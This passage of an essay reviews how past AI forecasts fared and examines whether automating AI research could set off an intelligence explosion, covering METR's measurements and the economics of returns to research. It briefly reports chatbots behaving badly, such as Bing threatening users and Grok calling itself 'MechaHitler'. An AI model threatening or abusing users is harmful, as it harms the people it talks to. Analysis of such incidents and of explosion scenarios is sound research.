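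The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but about a third of them (34 of the 95) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for predictors, because it makes the work sound urgent and nobody will check the date until late in their careers. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. If people say "twenty years" in 1965, 1985 and 2005, at most one of them can be right. Some of the clustering may simply arise because a person who thinks AI is eighty years away has little reason to publish a date.

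Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a joke that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only twelve fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This result doesn't support the law, and it is a small point against the "rapture of the nerds" explanation.

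The most quoted finding, that experts and amateurs made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority". This meant roughly that somebody had relied on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons. The column had 62 such entries, exactly the number of "experts" in the paper. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the spreadsheet.

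Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. In his new figures, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Members of the most optimistic group chose to spend their careers on the problem, and people who think a problem is nearly solvable are more likely to make that choice. The figures don't show which group is more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to doubt all the groups. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets such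 feedback.

### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough short-range predictions to get some feedback. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of change because he noticed that technology businesses often build what they intended but release it at the wrong time. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, both now past, in considerable detail.

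In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, marked them separately. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

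| Predictions for | Marked by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% or 94% | the rest |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil has two figures because he counted his correct predictions twice, finding 127 out of 147 the first time and 102 out of 108 the other. His marks are far higher than anyone else's, and some of the gap comes from how people count. For example, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes one bad prediction look half right. Another reader gave credit only when every part of a prediction was basically right, and put Kurzweil's score at 10% to 20%.

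Readers also suspected that Kurzweil calls a technology common once shops sell it, while most people wait until they see it around them. Neither habit explains a gap of more than forty points. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, since most of the predictions were specific claims rather than yes-or-no guesses, but nobody has worked out what percentage would come true by chance.

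The 2019 predictions were less accurate, and virtual reality was the largest source of error. All the assessors agreed that five predictions were flatly false, including one about three-dimensional phone calls so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. The prediction they thought most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also predicted that most teaching and meetings would take place remotely, which became true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

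Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is mostly right but ten years early. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and they should be assessed again then. One reader, who had assessed the earlier set of predictions but only skimmed the later one, thought Kurzweil was much better at predicting software, such as speech recognition and translation, than hardware and biology. That would cast some doubt on his 2045 date, which he calculated from hardware.

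Kurzweil's best-known short-range prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, looks likely to come true. In this test, a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is still open because its rules require two-hour interviews.

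### Novelists and futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know whether people who predict technology decades ahead do any better than guesswork. In 2022, on his blog Cold Takes, he explained why he had asked the consultancy Arb Research to look at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had thought hard about technologies rather like advanced AI, and nobody could complain that he had picked them because they turned out to be right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, scored only their nonfiction predictions and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky found this mildly encouraging, because people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast and practise giving probabilities might do better than three novelists writing casual essays. He admitted that he had no clear benchmark for telling a good record from a bad one.

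In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu assessed a different set of people and was much less impressed. He judged that the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time. He found the trend-spotter John Naisbitt, who worked from newspapers, too vague to score but better than most on the big picture. The designer Buckminster Fuller made too few checkable predictions for Luu to rate. Luu thought Kaku made his predictions by treating computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum" as a cure for every problem, and by expecting exponential progress in all of them.

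Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they looked at different people, but the harder problem is that the percentage of correct predictions means little unless it accounts for how difficult they were. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. Two markers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the record, because one might think this a shrewd guess for 1964 and the other might think that anyone cautious could have made it.

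Karnofsky and Luu also had different purposes. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a handful of accurate forecasts is enough to show that it isn't. Luu wanted to know whether people should use such forecasts to choose what to work on today. His stricter scoring is the better guide for that, because a vague prediction that looks right afterwards would not have helped anyone beforehand.

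### Too slow

Since about 2022, forecasters of AI progress have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of that year, which also produced the estimates of human extinction, had 169 participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled. One asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI did so in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political and economic questions, had given it 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

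The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't generally underestimate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The typical participant was also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The questions favored both rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, but trend extrapolation was also about as accurate as the participants' combined forecast.

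Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is a member of a forecasting panel and included his own forecasts in the review. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel had predicted lower scores than he did. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

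Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also thought about scores in the wrong way. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, it goes to 4%, 8%, 16% and then 32% in two years. Someone who sees the first step as "two more points" and expects two more each time would predict 10%. (No score can go on doubling for long, since it has to stop at 100%.)

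The worst miss was in mathematics. At the end of 2024, the median answer among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something like it in July 2025, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a result nobody could date. They were right, but that was no reason to think it was far off.

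Some forecasters did better than Todd's panel. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey asking them to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
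| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These people were unusually keen on AI. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, and their 40% was for a date a year earlier than the one for which Todd later predicted 32%. So Todd's "almost everyone" fits professional forecasters and the public better than it fits enthusiasts. But even the enthusiasts were off by a factor of two on revenue. Cotra, who came third of the 421, reported the same pattern on her blog Planned Obsolescence, with benchmark forecasts a little too high and a revenue forecast much too low.

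Her older forecast, which gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, also looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the error at about twenty years. He traces it mainly to her low estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She had based that estimate mostly on a study of progress on an image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy gains. Nobody can check the date itself yet, because transformative AI has not arrived.

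Company leaders have usually erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which were wrong. They include Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so this is not a fair sample. Todd's estimate is more favorable to the leaders and probably more accurate. He thinks that when a leader said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to eighteen.

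### Marking AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check the story as events unfolded. 2027 was their single most likely year, though many readers took it for the date they expected. The chance of an event happening by the end of its most likely year can still be less than even, because the probabilities of all the later years add up.

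In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the first part of the story by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moves in the story (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). In the story, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but OpenAI was not worth $500 billion until October. The rise took six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, and revenue rose slightly faster. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised this estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

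Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which warrants some suspicion, but they were stricter with themselves than Kurzweil was. Averaging all fifteen predictions would have given 75%. They decided against this because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which they thought was less informative about AI's abilities. The method they used gave a lower mark.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the parts without numbers to be roughly right, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. But the story has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they think the real lead was two months at most. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. In July 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They were unsure whether this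 counted, since users had partly provoked it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted fast progress, with human-level AI by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, four still unsettled and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade away.

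### The untested part

All the predictions in *AI 2027* that people have checked so far concern the period before AI takes over AI research. The story's most important claim is about how fast things move after that, so these checks can't confirm it. They do show skill at predicting benchmarks and revenue, but a person could be right about both and wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

The political writer Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have clearly been right. But they also predicted that AI would transform the world, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on employment or national income by now, so not everyone who expects a later transformation is surprised by their absence. Still, among the predictions that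 can be checked so far, none of those specific to a singularity that changes human life beyond recognition has come true.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate its participants had been on the settled questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, yet the experts had put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters had. Their overall accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate. The experts did better on the questions about AI progress, which is a reason to trust them more about the next benchmark.

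In 2030 the tournament will settle whether Bostrom says that human-level AI exists, a question closer to the singularity itself. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Naming one philosopher as the judge is a crude way around the lack of an agreed definition, but it means the forecasts can be scored.

Failed dates are also limited as evidence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1988 a sceptic could have pointed to twenty years of failure, but the event was nine years away. Kurzweil predicted 1998 by extending the trend in chess programs' ratings, and was one year out. Simon and Newell's failure showed that their method of choosing a date was poor, but it was very weak evidence about whether a computer could play chess that well.

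By Laplace's formula, each year without human-level AI slightly lowers the chance that it will arrive the next year. That chance was 1.9% in 2007, after 51 years of trying, and would be 1.4% in 2026 if human-level AI had still not arrived. The formula ignores everything researchers learned in the meantime.

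## Is automated AI research a known route?

A forecaster who knows a route can do better than Laplace's formula, because she can measure how far along it people are and how fast they are moving. The main candidate today is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI developers. An older candidate is copying a human brain.

### Copying a brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. An emulation is a computer model that follows a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. They divided the job into three stages:

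1. Scan a preserved brain in fine detail, for instance by cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each one under an electron microscope.
2. Use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice and turn the pictures into a working model.
3. Run the model on a fast enough computer, with a real or simulated body attached.

None of these stages requires a theory of intelligence, so emulation would not need McCarthy's missing idea. The engineers would have to understand single neurons and the connections between them, but not how the whole brain does algebra, just as a person can copy out a poem in a language she can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody working on AI had a clear measure of how far away success was.

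They also named the obstacles, one of which was that nobody knew how much detail a copy of the brain would need. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from a rough plan of its regions down to the quantum behaviour of its molecules. The most likely levels, according to experts at their workshop, would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations a second. A supercomputer first reached the lower figure in 2022.

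Scanning has been slower. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet built a simulation that does everything the worm does, partly because the diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. If the number of neurons in the largest complete map kept doubling at the same rate as between the worm and the fly, the first human map would arrive a little after 2100. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, though, and better scanners or better AI could shorten the wait a great deal. So brain emulation is a known route in a fairly strict sense, but most people now expect another route to get there first.

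### The loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the route that the leading AI companies have in mind. R&D is research and development. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. The loop they describe works like this:

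1. AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks in AI research.
2. The research improves AI software, which includes training methods, training data and the code that runs the models.
3. Better software makes models more capable, and it also makes them cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies on the same chips.
4. The better models and extra copies join the research workforce, and the next round of improvements comes sooner.

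Better chips would help too, but a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can put a new model to work almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software. They accept that older technologies also formed loops, since engineers use computers to design computers, but they think AI might replace the engineers as well as equip them.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) a day. On research tasks that take a person up to eight hours, models have generated about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it needed a hundred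 times as many tokens for the same work, the figure would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

Their main claim is that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, which could compress years of progress into months. AI research might be automated early because it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. They base their date on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to handle projects that take people several months. They call this extrapolation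 tentative and give no probability for it or for the intelligence explosion itself, so they have not made a forecast that anyone can score.

### What decides whether the loop speeds up

Whether the loop runs away depends on how the gains from a bigger workforce compare with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers usually model this with an equation that Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to the economist Charles Jones:

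dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a model does with a fixed amount of computing.
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software improves.
- E is the amount of effective research labour, from people and AI systems together.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get in one another's way or duplicate work.
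- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same labour always improves software by the same percentage a year. If it is above 0, the percentage falls as software gets better.
- c is a constant that fits the units together.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, which is c·A^(−β)·E^λ. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation on a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers, so E = k·A, where k is another constant. Substituting that in gives

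growth rate = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the power is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns parameter r is λ divided by β, so the growth rate rises when r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace. The table compares how many months each doubling would take in this case and in two others, one of which has λ = 1 and β = 1.5.

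| Doubling | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 18.0 |

With r at 1.39, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's curve for population. The last column also describes a feedback loop, in which AI systems do all the research and improve their successors, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

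### Estimating r

Nobody has observed a fully automated research loop, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research. Suppose that software and research labour each grew by a steady percentage a year. Software's growth rate, c·A^(−β)·E^λ, can stay constant only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. If software quality doubled every eight months and the number of researchers every twelve, r would be 12/8, or 1.5.

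Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made more elaborate estimates for three areas of AI research, including reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% range included values below 1, and the widest range ran from 0.38 to 2.71. They acknowledged that their measure of research labour in language models started from the number of published papers in the field, which is a poor guide to what companies do in private.

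Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also concluded, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. The rates of improvement they collected vary widely. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months, while for the video game Dota it halved about every 25 days. For language models, they settled on a halving time of six months. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the September paper with 20 others, so the two sets of conclusions are not independent.

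Computing power grew quickly over the same years, which probably makes these estimates too high. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer such improvements. On the other hand, most estimates leave out what companies do to a model after its main training, which has improved models considerably.

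The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it would mean that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord, like Jones, takes λ to be at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, so we can keep r at 1.39 and set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.72. The loop still speeds up, but a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. Economists have tested this equation only on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds at rates a hundred times higher.

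### How far along are the companies?

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, and at least one has tried to measure how much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the share of research and development that its model Claude "leads". Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines leading a task as completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of cases, Claude does at least large chunks of the work under close direction. It does not work entirely alone in any area that Anthropic measured.

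According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A route needs a scale like this so that people can tell which step they are on. But Anthropic rated its own work, and a quarter of the work may produce much less than a quarter of the progress.

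The amount of code produced is an even weaker guide. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested why Anthropic's researchers might be producing far more code without producing proportionately more research. AI may use twice as many lines as a person for the same task. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor programs that nobody would otherwise have written, which may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may also just enjoy using AI to write code. The note's guess is that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research, because progress also depends on computing power.

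The most thorough outside check came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main findings:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
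- AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which METR called a very uncertain estimate.
- Faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.
- Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it varies with the method of calculation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also warned that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. It gave little weight to the employees' own estimate that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. That estimate came from quick polls on Slack, and people who write code twelve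 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the conclusions harder to check. But he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, people inside Anthropic know part of the route in some detail, but forecasters outside the company can't use that knowledge because it is unpublished.

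The redactions matter most for the question of what might stop the loop. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its view several times during the work and had little confidence in the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. He still takes METR's result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), another name for the loop, may be less than a year away.

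That conclusion goes further than the evidence. METR measured how much faster a company moves when people direct the research and AI helps. The parameter r describes whether each speed-up would cause a bigger one if AI did all the research. The pace of progress could double once, because of one unusually good generation of models, and then stay at that level. Chan and colleagues say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

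### Harder ideas

Good data support Thorstad's main objection, that researchers make the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) showed that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s. It found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. It is therefore reasonable to expect that AI research, whether done by humans or machines, will take more and more effort for the same progress.

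Ideas will probably get harder to find, but r already takes this into account. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, progress would have sped up, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues measured research by spending, which includes equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower. By the same method, their figures for the whole American economy give an r of about a third, and a loop with those returns would slow down.

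So the objection depends on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the rest of the economy. Estimates of r for AI lie in between, above 1 but not safely. Thorstad's point is stronger against a long explosion than a short one. A value of r measured over the past decade may not hold for the next ten doublings, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

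In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an AI researcher argues that companies raise their benchmark scores partly by buying training data that looks almost identical to the tests, and that each further task costs more to solve than the last. This could account for some of the rise in METR's index. It would not explain why METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but that judgement rests partly on the evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

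### Scarce chips and awkward tasks

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which require chips. If a company's chips can run a hundred experiments a year at a tenth of the size of its largest training run, a million automated researchers would still have only a hundred results a year to learn from. More efficient training doesn't help if companies use the savings to make the largest run more ambitious, because the experiments then have to become more ambitious too. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 analysis of the limited data suggests that if experiments must keep pace with the largest runs in this way, software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

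Useful experiments may not have to be large. Researchers have known since 2020 that the performance of language models improves quite regularly with size, so a series of small experiments can predict the result of a large one. Better researchers might also choose better experiments. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, add that past improvements have made experiments cheaper and may continue to do so. But ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, and small tests would miss ideas that work only in large models. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how the size of their useful experiments has changed, but so far they haven't.

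The remaining objection concerns tasks that AI can't do. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a partial improvement helps:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job gets only about nine times faster, because people still do the last tenth at the old speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would speed up by about 35%. METR's estimate is much higher, so if Anthropic's 26% is roughly a share of working time, AI must also be speeding up the work that people direct closely.

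The natural reply is that the remaining tenth of tasks will shrink. In July 2026 Davidson and three colleagues showed in a model that, if automation of software and hardware research advances quickly enough, the loop can in principle run away before the remaining tasks hold it back. But Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would matter. They add that some processes simply take time, and a training run can last three months or more.

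### Two readings of the same evidence

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, universities and government. Everyone agreed that the companies were using AI to build AI. Some of those who study the subject see this as the start of Good's intelligence explosion. Others see ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper ledgers. The participants often talked past one another because they had different models in mind:

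| Model | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each gain brings the next one sooner | Progress stops speeding up although AI does nearly everything |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the gains become too small to sustain the loop | Progress keeps speeding up after AI takes over |
| Amdahl's law | AI takes over coding and experiments, and the remaining tasks set the pace | AI chooses research directions as well as people do |
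| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | People run out of such work |

Toner and colleagues give an example of how each side explains away awkward evidence. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer, and thought better tools would soon fix it. Similarly, when AI takes over more research tasks, one side sees the loop speeding up, while the other thinks AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that its progress is about to stall.

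Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% came a year after the workshop, and it fits both readings. So does METR's doubling, because both a loop and a very good tool would pass through that stage. Compilers, the programs that translate readable code into instructions for a machine, made programmers far more productive without setting off an explosion. But compilers did not design better compilers, and AI is beginning to do the equivalent. The evidence of 2026 has made "mundane" harder to defend but doesn't show which row of the table we are in. Data from later in the process, when AI does most of the work, would help, but by then there may be little time to use it.

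### The steps nobody has specified

The early part of this route is known by a reasonable standard. Researchers can list the tasks in AI research, measure how many of them AI performs and name the likely obstacles. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. They found several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for the top two. This gap is serious because full automation requires the top two, and data on them may not appear until shortly before full automation happens.

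The equation is less useful than it seems for the next step, from faster research to superintelligence. To justify E = k·A, Chan and colleagues assume either that software improvements let a company run more copies, or that a more capable model is worth proportionately more researchers. They call the second assumption potentially questionable. Ord notes that the first describes a "labour explosion", since the number of AI researchers grows but none of them becomes cleverer. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They give this as a reason r could be higher than the estimates, because more capable models would then count for more than the equation allows. It is equally a reason to doubt that anyone can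 say how much software quality an AI genius would require.

Training is another difficulty. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a model can immediately learn whether an attempt worked. AI research shares some of this advantage. In biology, results may take months and may be ambiguous. Once a model is better than people, they also can't easily write examples for it to copy. So a fully automated laboratory might produce systems that far exceed people at mathematics and computer security long before it produces a superintelligence, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

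The next step is the change in human life that "singularity" refers to. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things too. Others expected a long delay while companies gathered data on each new field. Toner and colleagues think the answer depends largely on how much data AI needs to learn a new task, and on how far simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error.

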